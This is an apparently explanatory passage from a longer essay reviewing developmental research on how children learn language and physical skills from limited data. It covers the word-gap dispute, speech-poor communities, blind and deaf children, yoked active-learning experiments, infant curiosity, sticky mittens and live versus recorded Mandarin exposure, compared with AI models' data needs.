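Infants also see a few objects very often and most others rarely. In 2017, Clerkin, Smith and colleagues published a study of 147 mealtimes from eight infants aged about eight to ten months. Objects such as tables, chairs, bowls and spoons appeared most often, and their names are among the first that American children learn. By contrast, standard image collections for training AI models often include about the same number of pictures of each kind of object. A baby who has seen one spoon from hundreds of angles may need to hear its name only a few times. But Clerkin and her colleagues compared what these eight infants saw with the words that children in general learn early,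 so they did not show that seeing an object more often made any of the eight learn its name sooner.

### The dispute over quantity

The best-known claim about how much speech children hear comes from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month until the children were three. In their 1995 book, they reported that children of professional parents heard about 2,150 words an hour and children in families on welfare about 620. Over four years of 14-hour days, that difference adds up to about 31 million words, hence the name "30-million-word gap". Only six of the families were on welfare, and an observer was in the room for every recording.

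Sperry, Sperry and Miller challenged the claim in 2019 with recordings of 42 children from five American communities. Children from families with similar incomes heard very different amounts of speech, and the totals rose a lot when the researchers counted everyone who spoke to the child and talk the child could overhear. Golinkoff and colleagues replied that the study included no professional families to compare with Hart and Risley's, and that nobody had shown that overheard speech helps children who are just beginning to learn a language.

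The disputed gap in how many words children hear is small compared with the gap between children and AI models. By Hart and Risley's own figures, children who heard three and a half times as many words had about twice the recorded vocabulary at age three, roughly 1,100 different words against 500.

The largest study of everyday recordings looked in many ways for an effect of mothers' education on how much children vocalised, and found none. Bergelson and colleagues (2023), in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, used the same kind of software to analyse more than 2,500 day-long recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries. According to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023), children made 27 more vocalisations an hour for every 100 adult vocalisations they heard, and the effect grew with age.

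This doesn't refute Hart and Risley, because how often a child makes speech-like sounds is a different measure from how many words she knows. It also doesn't show that talk from adults makes children talk, because an hour full of conversation contains many vocalisations from both sides, whoever started it. According to PsyPost's *Global psychology study overturns conventional wisdom on language development in children*, the data are correlational, and researchers still need software that can separate speech to the child from speech the child overhears.

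### Conversational turns

If interaction makes children's data so useful, conversational turns should predict learning better than the amount of talk does, and several studies have found that they do. Zimmerman and colleagues (2009) recorded 275 families. When they analysed adult words, television and conversational turns together, only the turns still predicted children's language scores. Gilkerson and colleagues (2018) retested 146 children they had recorded as infants or toddlers about ten years earlier. The number of turns at 18 to 24 months accounted for 14 to 27 percent of the variation in later IQ and language scores, after allowing for social class. Romeo and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 36 children aged four to six as they listened to stories. Children who had more turns at home showed more activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language.

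These results are weaker evidence than they appear. LENA's software counts a turn whenever an adult and the child vocalise within five seconds of each other, even if they aren't talking to each other. It will therefore count more turns for a talkative child than for a quiet one with the same adult. Since early talkers tend to be good talkers later, turns could predict language scores even if the child learned nothing from them.

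Experiments can remove this problem by changing how adults respond. *Fostering Infant/Toddler Mental Health and Language in Underserved Family Child Care Settings* reports a trial in which coaches worked with people who look after small children in their own homes. The children vocalised more than those whose carers were still on a waiting list, although the adults did not say more words. The rise in conversational turns was too uncertain to rule out chance, and the children also heard less television, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

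### Communities where adults rarely address infants

In some communities, adults seldom talk to infants. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) uses observations of the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Observers visited groups of households and noted every half hour what each person was doing. Someone was talking one-on-one to the infant in only 18 of the 1,546 observations of infants under one, which works out to 0.7 minutes per hour. Other people in the same places received more than four minutes per hour. Children received less than a minute per hour until they were four, and didn't catch up with everyone else until they were eight to eleven.

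The estimate rests on only 18 sightings, so by chance alone it could range from about 0.4 to 1.1 minutes. A study of middle-class families in Boston in the 1970s found about ten minutes an hour, but differences in method make the two figures hard to compare. The Boston observers counted any five-second stretch in which the mother made a sound, while the Tsimane figure leaves out speech to groups. Later audio recordings put the maximum for Tsimane children at 4.8 minutes, which is still low.

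Casillas and colleagues found that ten Tseltal children under about three years old heard an average of 3.63 minutes of speech directed to them per hour, roughly a third of the North American rate. They were within earshot of another 21 minutes per hour of talk between other people. In *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, Schick and Stoll (2025) compared their recordings of 12 Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon with earlier work and found that several other small communities are similar.

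| Community | Speech to the child, minutes per hour | Other speech nearby, minutes per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane, Bolivia (first year, one-on-one) | 0.7 | no comparable figure | Cristia and colleagues |
| Tseltal, Mexico | 3.6 | 21.1 | Casillas and colleagues |
| Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea | 3.1 | 35.9 | Schick and Stoll |
| Shipibo-Konibo, Peru | 3.9 | 16.3 | Schick and Stoll |

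The Tseltal children reached the three milestones that Casillas and her colleagues checked at about the same ages as Western children. Western infants begin to babble in speech-like syllables at around seven months, say their first words at around twelve and combine words soon after eighteen. Among the Tseltal infants, speech-like sounds rose from 9 percent of vocalisations before six months to 58 percent between ten and fourteen months, compared with about 60 percent in a sample of American one-year-olds. All five Tseltal children aged 14 months or more combined words. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) also found no delay among children on Rossel Island.

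These measures are coarse. The Tseltal sample has one recording per child and an eight-month gap between the 14-month-old and the next oldest, so it could reveal a long delay but might not reveal a short one. The milestones also measure when children start to talk, not how many words they know, and studies of Western families find that child-directed speech is most clearly linked to vocabulary.

The observers of the Tsimane recorded activities but did not test language. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* gives one hint of a disadvantage. It used a task in which people repeat made-up words, which tests how well they hold speech sounds in mind. Tsimane children and adults scored lower than people in earlier studies elsewhere, even in comparisons matched for age, literacy and word length. But those studies differed in other ways, so the lower scores may have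 another cause.

### Whether overhearing fills the gap

Tseltal mothers carry their infants on their backs for most of the day, which gives the infants a close view of adult conversation. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested how well 21 of these infants, aged 5 to 15 months, understood words. Each infant sat on their mother's lap in front of two pictures while the mother named one. The researchers measured how much longer the infant looked at a picture when the mother named it than when she named the other one. The difference averaged about 12 percentage points and was positive for all eight pairs of common nouns. At 10 to 13 months the average was 13 points, compared with about 6 in an earlier study of American infants of that age.

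The infants could have learned these nouns from the little speech that adults address to them. Foushee and Srinivasan therefore also tested four respectful greetings that Tseltal adults use only with each other. Infants looked more at the right kind of person, such as an old woman rather than a young man, and 11 of the 15 who gave enough data for the simplest measure had positive scores. But the average across infants narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis with more of the data gave a very strong result, but it probably overstates how certain that result is, because it counted every 20 milliseconds of looking as a separate observation and a single glance lasts much longer. The experiment is good evidence that infants can learn from overhearing, though not that they learn most of their words this way.

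Casillas and her colleagues doubt that overheard speech is the main way Tseltal children learn language. The children had less of it around them as they grew older, several people often talked at once, and nobody knows how much the children were listening. The researchers suggest that short bursts of conversation may contribute more. In the liveliest minutes of the day, people spoke to the children at a rate of 13 minutes an hour, nearly four times the average. These bursts may come during familiar routines, when it is easier to guess what people mean, and naps in between could help the children retain what they heard. The recordings provide no direct evidence for either idea. In *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, Casillas says that child-directed speech still matters but that timing and context may be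 crucial too.

Other studies also suggest that children learn a lot from the small amount of speech directed to them. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow compared Yucatec Mayan toddlers with toddlers in Chicago, who at about 14 months received 11 times as many utterances. The variety of words that adults addressed to the Mayan children at two predicted the children's vocabulary at almost three. Schick and Stoll found that the words a Shipibo-Konibo child used most in a recording matched the words in speech to that child better than those in the surrounding talk. From the age of two, speech from other children predicted the child's words better than speech from adults did. However, this match doesn't directly measure learning, because two people talking about a canoe will both say "canoe" a lot. In *Beyond adult speech*, Bulgarelli (2026) argues that theories of language learning have paid too little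 attention to talk from other children, which is common in places where siblings and cousins share the childcare.

How efficient children seem depends on how much they learn from overheard speech. At an assumed 150 words a minute and 12 waking hours a day, a Tseltal child would be within earshot of about 24 million words by 18 months, of which about 3.6 million would be directed at the child. If children learn a great deal from overheard speech, then much of their data is neither chosen for them nor part of an exchange, which weakens the data-and-interaction account. If they learn little from it, they are learning from about a seventh of the words around them, and their advantage over language models is larger. Supporters of the data-and-interaction account would then have to show that a few minutes of well-timed conversation teach as much as many hours of ordinary speech.

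### Growing up blind

Tseltal children can still see and hear what happens around them, but blind children cannot follow an adult's gaze or see what she is pointing at. They do still have touch, hearing and conversation. In 2024, Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared parents' reports on 40 children blind from birth with those on more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children's spoken vocabularies were about half a year behind on average, though the delay varied widely. Their proportions of nouns and verbs, and of concrete and abstract words, were similar to those in sighted children's vocabularies.

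The delay does not seem to last. In DeSmith's *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*, Bergelson says that the language skills of blind and sighted adults are largely indistinguishable. Blind children even learn to use words about sight. Landau and Gleitman described a blind three-year-old, Kelli, in their 1985 book *Language and Experience*. When they asked her to "look up", she reached up and kept her head still, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. Kelli had taken "look" to mean exploring with the hands, which fit how people used the word with her.

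So sight speeds up early word learning but isn't necessary for it. This supports Patel's objection to counting sensory input as training data, because a blind child gets none of the visual data that LeCun counts but falls only about six months behind in vocabulary. Blind children can still hear a dog bark and feel its fur, though, so children may need some sensory experience to tie words to.

### Growing up unable to move or speak

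Studying children with severe motor impairments is one way to test how much language learning depends on exploring with the body. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles but usually spares the brain, and children with type II can sit but never walk on their own. In 2002, Sieratzki and Woll reported that these children learned language on time or even early. Children also don't need to babble or talk to learn to understand language. In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak but understood complicated English sentences.

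Results are less uniform for children with severe cerebral palsy who can't speak. Geytenbeek and colleagues tested 68 of them in 2015 with a task that let them choose pictures without speech or normal hand control. Some understood language about as well as other children their age, and others were far behind. The brain damage that causes cerebral palsy can also impair language directly, so poor scores don't show that limited movement was the cause. Good scores do show that a child can learn to understand language without walking, handling objects freely or speaking. These children miss most physical exploration, but they can still choose where to look and interact with their carers, who often respond to a glance or a sound.

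### Deaf children with early and late access to language

Sign language can give a deaf child everything that speech provides if people around her use it. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth reach the main language milestones at about the usual ages. But more than 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. In 2021, Caselli, Pyers and Lieberman studied 78 such children who were learning American Sign Language. Those who began before six months had vocabularies typical of deaf children with signing parents, even though most of their own parents were still learning the language. Children can therefore learn a language without hearing and without a parent who is fluent in it.

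Many deaf children get much less language, because their hearing aids or implants may not give them enough speech to learn from and nobody signs to them until they reach school or later. They also miss the conversations that go with language, though they can see, move, play and communicate in simple ways with their families. In 1990, Elissa Newport tested 30 deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had started at birth had the best command of its complex word forms, followed by those who had started between four and six, and then those who had started after twelve. All three groups handled basic word order well.

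In 2002, Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi separated the effect of learning a language late from the effect of having little language in early childhood. They compared deaf adults who had all learned to sign at similar ages, in later childhood or adolescence. Those who had heard and spoken English before losing their hearing did well in American Sign Language, while those who had been deaf from birth and had little language of any kind in early childhood did poorly. In a second test, on English grammar, deaf adults who had signed from early childhood did about as well as hearing adults whose first language was a spoken language other than English. Both groups did much better than deaf adults without an early language.

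This is strong evidence that a child needs other people to give her a language early, signed or spoken, as well as her brain, her senses and her own exploration. These children went without both linguistic data and linguistic interaction, so it is less clear how much each loss mattered. If the brain has an especially good algorithm for learning language, that algorithm works much less well when the data arrive late.

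The case of Jim, a hearing boy with deaf parents, comes closer to separating data from interaction. His parents did not sign to him, and he heard English mainly from television. In 1981, Sachs, Bard and Johnson reported that at almost four he spoke in oddly built sentences and was well behind for his age. He improved quickly once an adult began talking with him regularly. This suggests that hearing a language without being spoken to is a poor substitute for conversation. But Jim was only one child, and nobody measured how closely he had followed the television.

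### Languages that children build themselves

Some deaf children who have never been shown a language they can use invent systems of gestures, known as home sign, to communicate with their families. In 1998, Goldin-Meadow and Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children strung gestures together in consistent orders, for example by putting the gesture for an object before the gesture for what was done to it. The American and Taiwanese children's gestures resembled each other more than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers.

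Home sign shows that some of the structure in children's language comes from the learner. Machine learning researchers call this contribution an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. But home sign is far from a full language. In 2011, Spaepen and colleagues found that four adult home signers in Nicaragua, who held jobs and handled money, could not reliably match exact quantities larger than three. They had no words for the numbers and apparently had not worked out a substitute.

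Children can also learn to use some forms of a language more consistently than the people they learn it from. Singleton and Newport studied Simon, a deaf boy whose deaf parents had both learned American Sign Language in their teens. He saw almost no signing except theirs. His parents produced certain verb forms correctly about 70 percent of the time, but at seven Simon got nearly 90 percent right, about as many as children whose parents had signed from birth. He had apparently picked out the most common pattern and used it more consistently than his parents did. A language model can do something similar if it always gives its most probable answer, so making patterns more consistent is not unique to the brain.

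In Nicaragua, deaf children who had used home sign came together in new schools from the late 1970s and began to build a shared language. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek compared generations of its signers in 2004. To describe a cat rolling down a hill, the first generation usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as hearing people do when they gesture. Children who arrived later and learned from them more often used one sign for rolling and another for descending, which lets signers reuse each sign in other sentences. Home signers presumably have the same abilities as these children but lack a community of people who use and pass on the same signs.

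## Experiments on curiosity and bodily action

Recordings of daily life can show what a child sees and hears, but not whether she learns more from it because she chose it. A toddler who picks up a cup gets a good view of it, and she gets that view when she is interested in cups. Experimenters can separate these two benefits with a yoked control, a second learner who receives exactly what the first one chose.

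The full design adds a third group that receives a random sample. The results are harder to interpret when the learners are people or animals rather than copies of a model. If the choosers beat the yoked group, the yoked design can't show whether their choices fitted the gaps in what each of them knew or whether having to choose kept them alert.

### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein used a yoked design in 1963 to test whether animals have to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. They raised eight of their ten pairs of kittens in darkness until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old. The other two pairs spent a few hours a day in the light but were held still.

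Each pair then spent three hours a day in a small carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten wore a harness at one end of a bar and walked around as it liked. Its partner sat in a gondola at the other end with its feet off the floor. Chains and pulleys passed the walker's movements on to the gondola, so both kittens saw the stripes go by in much the same way.

After about 30 hours, the walkers put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they blinked at approaching objects. On every trial, they also avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. The passengers stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one and failed the other two tests. Their eyes still followed moving objects, and after two days of running free in a lit room they behaved normally.

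By this measure, the passengers learned nothing from 30 hours of passive viewing, so we can't calculate how many times less data the walkers needed. But the two kittens didn't receive the same data. The walker also had signals from its own muscles and could learn that a step forward brings the table edge closer. The passenger saw the edge come closer without taking a step. Held and Hein tested how well kittens guide their movements by sight, and to do that a kitten has to learn how its movements change what it sees.

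Some critics suspected that the kittens that rode were frightened or had stopped paying attention. In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower let each kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens could later guide themselves with the walking eye but not with the riding eye, which rules out general fear or poor health but not boredom during the rides. Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens prevented from walking learned to avoid the deep side if they'd had something interesting to watch. Attention may therefore explain part of what Held and Hein attributed to movement.

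### Adults who choose their own examples

In *Human Active Learning* (2008), Castro, Kalish and colleagues gave 33 students a version of the threshold problem. The researchers showed them artificial shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth, described these as alien eggs, and said that spiky eggs usually hatched snakes and smooth ones usually hatched birds. The students had to find the shape at which the eggs switched from mostly hatching snakes to mostly hatching birds. Fourteen students chose which eggs to hatch, and 13 watched randomly chosen eggs. Each student did five sessions of 45 eggs, with a different proportion of misleading results in each session.

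When few or no results were misleading, the choosers' guesses were closer to the true boundary throughout the session. Castro and colleagues fitted a curve to the choosers' errors and compared its slope with what theory guarantees for a learner that asks good questions. The slopes convert into the number of eggs needed to halve the error:

| Misleading results | Students who chose | Theoretical guarantee |
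|---|---|---|
| None | 22 eggs | 2 eggs |
| 5 percent | 17 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 19 | 6 |
| 20 percent | 23 | 13 |
| 40 percent | 139 | 139 |

With no misleading results, the students needed 11 times as many questions as the guarantee allows, and 22 times as many as a perfect binary search. In the last row, they match the guarantee only because hardly any progress is possible. At that rate, 45 eggs reduce the error by about a fifth, and the students who chose did no better than those who watched.

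The comparison is a little unfair to the students. People could reliably tell two eggs apart only if they differed by about 6 percent of the whole range, and binary search narrows the range that far in four questions. After that, even a student with a perfect strategy couldn't see which egg to pick, so a curve fitted to all 45 eggs understates how good the students' questions were at the start.

The experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much data was saved either. Students who watched random eggs improved much more slowly than an ideal learner would have, and at two of the five noise levels they didn't measurably improve. Six more students watched eggs chosen by a nearly optimal program. When many results were misleading, these students did better than those who chose their own eggs, but mostly because they placed their guess where the program had last looked.

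In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) used all three groups of the yoked design. They argue that people collect data to test their own hypothesis, so the same data are less useful to someone with a different one. In their task, people learned to tell from a television antenna's size or angle which of two channels it receives. Someone who suspects that the channel changes at a certain size will design antennas close to that size. A yoked partner who suspects a different size sees the same antennas but learns less from them about whether her own hypothesis is right.

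In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank repeated the experiment online with 52 people, who each saw 96 antennas. Those who designed their own antennas classified new ones more accurately than those who received random ones. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original experiment. The average person who designed antennas therefore did better than about 77 percent of the other group.

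Their regression results can be used to estimate roughly how much data choosing saved. If the choosers were the baseline group, as they would be by default in most statistical software, the receivers needed nearly all of their 96 antennas to become as accurate as the choosers were after 16, or about six times as much data. To match the choosers' final accuracy, the receivers would have needed about 230 antennas, or 2.4 times as many, assuming they kept improving at the same rate.

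A second experiment, with 196 people, included yoked learners, who did worse than the choosers although they saw the same antennas. This replicated the original finding that, at least in this task, yoked learners gained no advantage from examples that someone else had chosen well.

It is less clear that choosing helped because of the match between data and hypothesis. In Markant and Gureckis's original experiment, choosing helped when size or angle alone decided the channel but not when a combination of the two did. They could therefore argue that choosing doesn't just make people more attentive, because greater attention should help with both problems. But MacDonald and Frank found an advantage on both. Their volunteers were also working alone at home for a dollar, and people lose focus more easily when they click through someone else's antennas than when they design their own.

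MacDonald and Frank then had another 176 people do one block of learning from random examples and one block of choosing their own. Those who received random examples first improved more than those who chose first, and they picked antennas closer to the boundary when they chose. Choosing well seems to require some idea of what the problem is. Infants get experience in roughly this order, since they can watch for months before they can reach for things.

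### Children in control

Control can also improve memory. Ruggeri and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 5 to 11 to remember 64 objects. The children chose the order and pace for half of the objects and watched a replay of another child's choices for the other half. They recognised more of the objects they had controlled, though the advantage was small in five-year-olds and grew with age. Control didn't give them better data, since they saw every object either way. In *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) list better memory as a separate benefit of control, alongside being able to concentrate on useful information the learner doesn't yet have.

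Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) found that preschoolers can design informative experiments. They showed four- and five-year-olds a machine that lit up when certain beads touched it. Some children saw that every bead worked, and others saw that only some did. Each child then got two pairs of beads, one that came apart and one glued together. About half of the children who had seen some beads fail pulled the loose pair apart and tried each bead separately, and almost none of the others did. When children had only a glued pair, some stood it on end so that one bead touched the machine at a time. Testing the beads separately can show whether one or both work, which a child couldn't learn by repeatedly testing them together.

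Children are worse at experiments with several variables. MacDonald and Frank cite work by Klahr and Nigam (2004) in which schoolchildren who explored on their own often failed to discover that a fair test changes only one thing at a time. If self-directed learning explains much of children's efficiency, it probably does so in problems where a simple action gives a clear answer.

### Measuring curiosity

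Researchers who study what babies attend to use three quantities. Surprisal measures how unlikely an event was. Information gain measures how much less uncertain the learner is afterwards. Learning progress measures how much the learner's predictions have improved:

surprisal = −log₂ P(event)

information gain = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h)

learning progress = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

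Here P(h) is the learner's belief in hypothesis h, and the entropy H measures her uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a baby watches two boxes, each of which shows either a duck or a ball whenever it opens. She already knows that the first box is random. The second shows one of the toys nine times out of ten, but she doesn't know which.

| Event | Surprisal | Information gain | Chance of guessing the next toy wrongly |
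|---|---|---|---|
| Random box shows a duck | 1 bit | 0 bits | stays at 50 percent |
| Second box shows a duck | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | falls from 50 to 18 percent |
| Second box then shows a ball | 2.5 bits | −0.53 bits | rises from 18 to 50 percent |

The two ducks are equally surprising, but she learns only from the second. The ball is the most surprising event, yet it leaves her knowing no more than she did at the start. A baby attracted only by surprise would keep watching the random box indefinitely, and some curious artificial agents get stuck in a similar way. A baby attracted by learning progress would soon leave it for the second box, and would leave that one too once she knew which toy was more likely.

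### What infants attend to

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences of objects appearing on a screen and calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner. Babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. Looking away at these points keeps them from wasting time on what they already know, and perhaps on what they can't yet learn. Poli and colleagues (2020) measured learning progress more directly, by how much each event would change an ideal learner's estimates. Their eight-month-olds tended to keep watching a sequence while there was still something to learn from it and to look away when there wasn't.

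In a more recent MIT experiment, 144 babies saw the same cartoon animals repeatedly, with a new one now and then. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, how long they looked fit a model of rational exploration. They looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, which a simple preference for novelty would also predict.

These experiments measured where babies look, which isn't the same as how much they learn. To test whether choosing what to watch lets babies learn from less data, researchers would have to show one baby what another had chosen to watch and then test both. Kidd, Poli and their colleagues didn't do this.

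A baby may look longer at a ball that seems to pass through a wall because the event breaks a rule or because the scene looks different. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 published and unpublished studies and found that both kinds of novelty affect infants' looking. So babies do respond to broken expectations, but a long look alone doesn't prove that they have noticed one.

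Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested whether surprise affects what babies learn. Some 11-month-olds saw a ball apparently roll through a solid wall, and others saw the wall stop it. An experimenter then showed all of them that the ball made a particular sound. Only the babies who had seen the impossible event showed signs of having learned the sound. Since all the babies had the same exposure to the sound, surprise made some of them learn more from it. When the surprised babies got to play with the ball, they tended to bang it on the table, while babies who had seen a toy float in mid-air tended to drop it. The experimenters had arranged these surprises, though, so the babies didn't find them by exploring.

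Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) studied pointing as a way of asking. An adult held up two unfamiliar toys, waited for a 16-month-old to point at one, and then showed what one of the toys could do. Babies copied the action more often if the adult had demonstrated the toy they pointed at. Lucca and Wilbourn (2018) similarly found that 18-month-olds learned an object's name better if they had pointed at the object than if they had only looked at it or reached for it. Neither experiment had a yoked group. A baby who points at a toy is already interested in it, so these results may be due more to attention than to a well-chosen question. In either case, babies are more likely to remember a demonstration when an adult gives it in response to their pointing.

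Adults don't always look for the most useful information. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, describe people choosing unpredictable outcomes over more informative ones. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer questions that help them decide between two possibilities over questions that address all the possibilities at once. These narrower questions require less thought, but people may need to ask more of them.

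### Learning to reach with sticky mittens

The best-known attempt to give infants bodily experience early uses mittens covered in Velcro. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for and grasp a toy, but if the toy has Velcro too, it sticks to the mitten when they swat at it. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues had parents play this game with their babies for ten minutes a day over two weeks. The trained babies then made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies.

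Later results were mixed. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 follow-up studies. Only five independent sets of data addressed reaching and grasping. Two showed an immediate benefit, one showed a benefit two months later and on a different measure, and two showed none. In one of the successful experiments, trained babies went from reaching and grasping 12 percent of the time to 30 percent, while babies who had only watched went from 5 to 12 percent. Both groups improved by a factor of about two and a half, and the trained group had started well ahead.

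van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, ran a larger test and published their plan in advance. One of them, Klaus Libertus, had carried out some of the earlier successful experiments. They assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds at random to mittens, to watching a parent move the toys, or to no training. Motion sensors tracked the babies' fingers. Over two weeks, the average number of trials with a reach rose from 2.5 to 4 out of eight, and it rose about equally in all three groups. Parents had logged about 90 minutes of mitten training on average, less than the planned 140, but the results were the same when the researchers looked only at babies who had trained for at least an hour.

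The mittens have had a more consistent effect on how babies see other people's actions. In the usual test, a hand repeatedly reaches for one of two toys until the baby loses interest. The experimenter then swaps the toys. If the baby looks longer when the hand reaches to the same place for the other toy than when it reaches to the other place for the same toy, she apparently saw the earlier reaches as aimed at the toy. Sommerville and colleagues found in 2005 that three-month-olds passed this test after 200 seconds with the mittens but not without them. In two later studies, Gerson and Woodward added babies who only watched someone else pick up toys with mittens, each for as long as another baby had played. Only the babies who had worn the mittens passed.

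Babies normally pass this test at five or six months, two or three months later than the trained babies did, but two findings suggest that three minutes of action did not replace that much development. First, in one of Gerson and Woodward's studies, the babies passed only when the test used the toys they had played with. Second, untrained babies can also succeed when the events are easier to interpret. Liu (2019) tested 152 babies who had not had the training and couldn't yet reach. Some of them noticed when a hand took a needlessly roundabout path, especially if the hand clearly changed something when it touched the object. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that three-month-olds can also work out the goal of a reach without any practice at reaching. In the usual test, a person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, so the goal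 could be either the toy or the place, and the mittens may simply teach babies to expect the toy.

In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) reanalysed individual looking times from 650 babies in eight papers. The strongest influences were whether an action had a visible effect and whether its goal was unambiguous. In a supplementary analysis of the toy-swapping test, mitten training lengthened looks at the unexpected reach by an estimated one second, with a plausible range from one second shorter to three seconds longer. An unambiguous goal added 3.4 seconds, with a range from 0.6 to 6.5, but even that effect became uncertain when the model allowed for similarities among experiments from the same paper.

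Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff concluded in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (2025) that acting influences how infants see other people's actions, but not necessarily because it trains the motor system. Their 2026 paper, *Exploring infant action processing*, suggests that infants may instead use information they picked up by acting, such as what happens when a hand touches a toy. If so, a clear demonstration could sometimes replace physical practice.

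Practice may help most when a child has almost learned a skill. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), researchers trained nine-month-olds to use a tool, then tested whether they would copy an adult's goal. The training mainly helped infants who had been less able to use one object to get another before the training.

Infants use a lot of data to learn how to move. Toddlers who are learning to walk take more than 2,000 steps and fall 17 times an hour, according to work by Karen Adolph that van den Berg and colleagues cite. At six hours of activity a day, that would be about a million steps in three months. Toddlers produce this data themselves by moving around, and they get immediate feedback on each attempt.

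### From a short task to a childhood

The best estimate from these experiments is that adults who choose their own examples need two to six times fewer of them in a simple task. Even if choosing reduced the data a child needs for everything by a factor of six, a 100,000-fold gap in language data would only shrink to about 17,000-fold. The infant studies don't provide a comparable estimate, because most of them measured attention or tested whether babies had learned one particular thing.

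Savings in data multiply only if learning one thing also reduces the data needed for the next. Otherwise, the saving stays the same size even when it is repeated over many years. A child who needs half as many examples for each of 10,000 words still needs half as many in total. A twofold saving would have to multiply about 17 times to account for the whole gap, and a sixfold saving between six and seven times.

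There is some evidence that early learning can speed up later learning. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues had a small group of 17-month-olds play with a few sets of objects over several weeks. The objects in each set shared a name and a shape but differed in colour and material. The children learned to expect things of the same shape to have the same name, and outside the laboratory they learned names for objects much faster than untrained children. An adult chose the objects, so this was a benefit of teaching, but a child who sorts and compares her own toys might discover the same rule.

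A half-hour experiment would miss most of such a benefit, because it ends before the child can use what she has learned. It also gives her a problem someone else picked. The MIT psychologist Laura Schulz points out that toddlers come up with problems nobody gave them, such as putting clothespins on a cat. A yoked experiment lasting a whole childhood would have to prevent one child from making any choices of her own, so no one will run it on people.

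## Experiments on teaching and live interaction

Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they become much worse at hearing differences that the language around them doesn't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of a foreign language could reverse this decline and whether recordings would work as well as a person.

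### Five hours of Mandarin

In the first experiment, 32 nine-month-old Americans from homes where people spoke only English came to the laboratory for 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Half sat with native Mandarin speakers, who read to them from children's books and played with puppets and a toy train. The other half did the same things with English speakers. Each session had one to three babies, and the speaker often looked them in the eye and used their names.

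Afterwards, each baby heard one Mandarin syllable repeatedly and could make a mechanical toy appear by turning her head when it changed to another. The two differed only in how quickly the opening consonant reached full loudness, a difference English doesn't use. In a second experiment, another 32 babies heard Mandarin from a television or from the soundtrack alone. The recordings showed the same speakers looking into the camera, with the same books and toys.

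| Group | Babies who finished | Mandarin syllables heard | Attention, from 1 to 5 | Correct on the Mandarin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | about 33,000 | 3.5 | 66 percent |
| Live English | 11 | none | 3.6 | 57 percent |
| Mandarin on video | 15 | about 50,000 | 2.8 | no better than live English |
| Mandarin soundtrack | 13 | about 50,000 | 1.5 | no better than live English |

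The babies who heard live Mandarin did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. They had heard about 22,000 words of Mandarin, assuming 1.5 syllables a word. By Frank's estimates, a ten-month-old has heard one to ten million words of her own language, roughly 45 to 450 times as many. But the American babies could probably hear the difference a few months earlier, so they may only have been recovering an ability. And with ten babies in the group, the comparison could have missed a fairly large gap between them and the babies in Taiwan.

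The comparison between live and recorded speech also has weaknesses. Kuhl and her colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so they didn't assign babies at random to live or recorded speech. A third of the babies in the first experiment didn't finish, compared with an eighth in the second. Babies also paid less attention to the recordings, which could explain much of the live speaker's advantage. Attention can't explain all of it, since babies who watched the video were far more attentive than those who heard only the soundtrack but learned no more.

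A partner could reduce the amount of data a child needs in at least three ways. She could give better examples, for instance by pronouncing a word clearly. She could give ordinary examples when the child is alert and looking at the right thing. Or the child could treat her choice of example as evidence, as in the line game, where a learner that expected help inferred more from the same two cells. Clearer or more plentiful sounds can't explain the Mandarin result, because the recordings came from the same speakers and contained more of the tested syllables.

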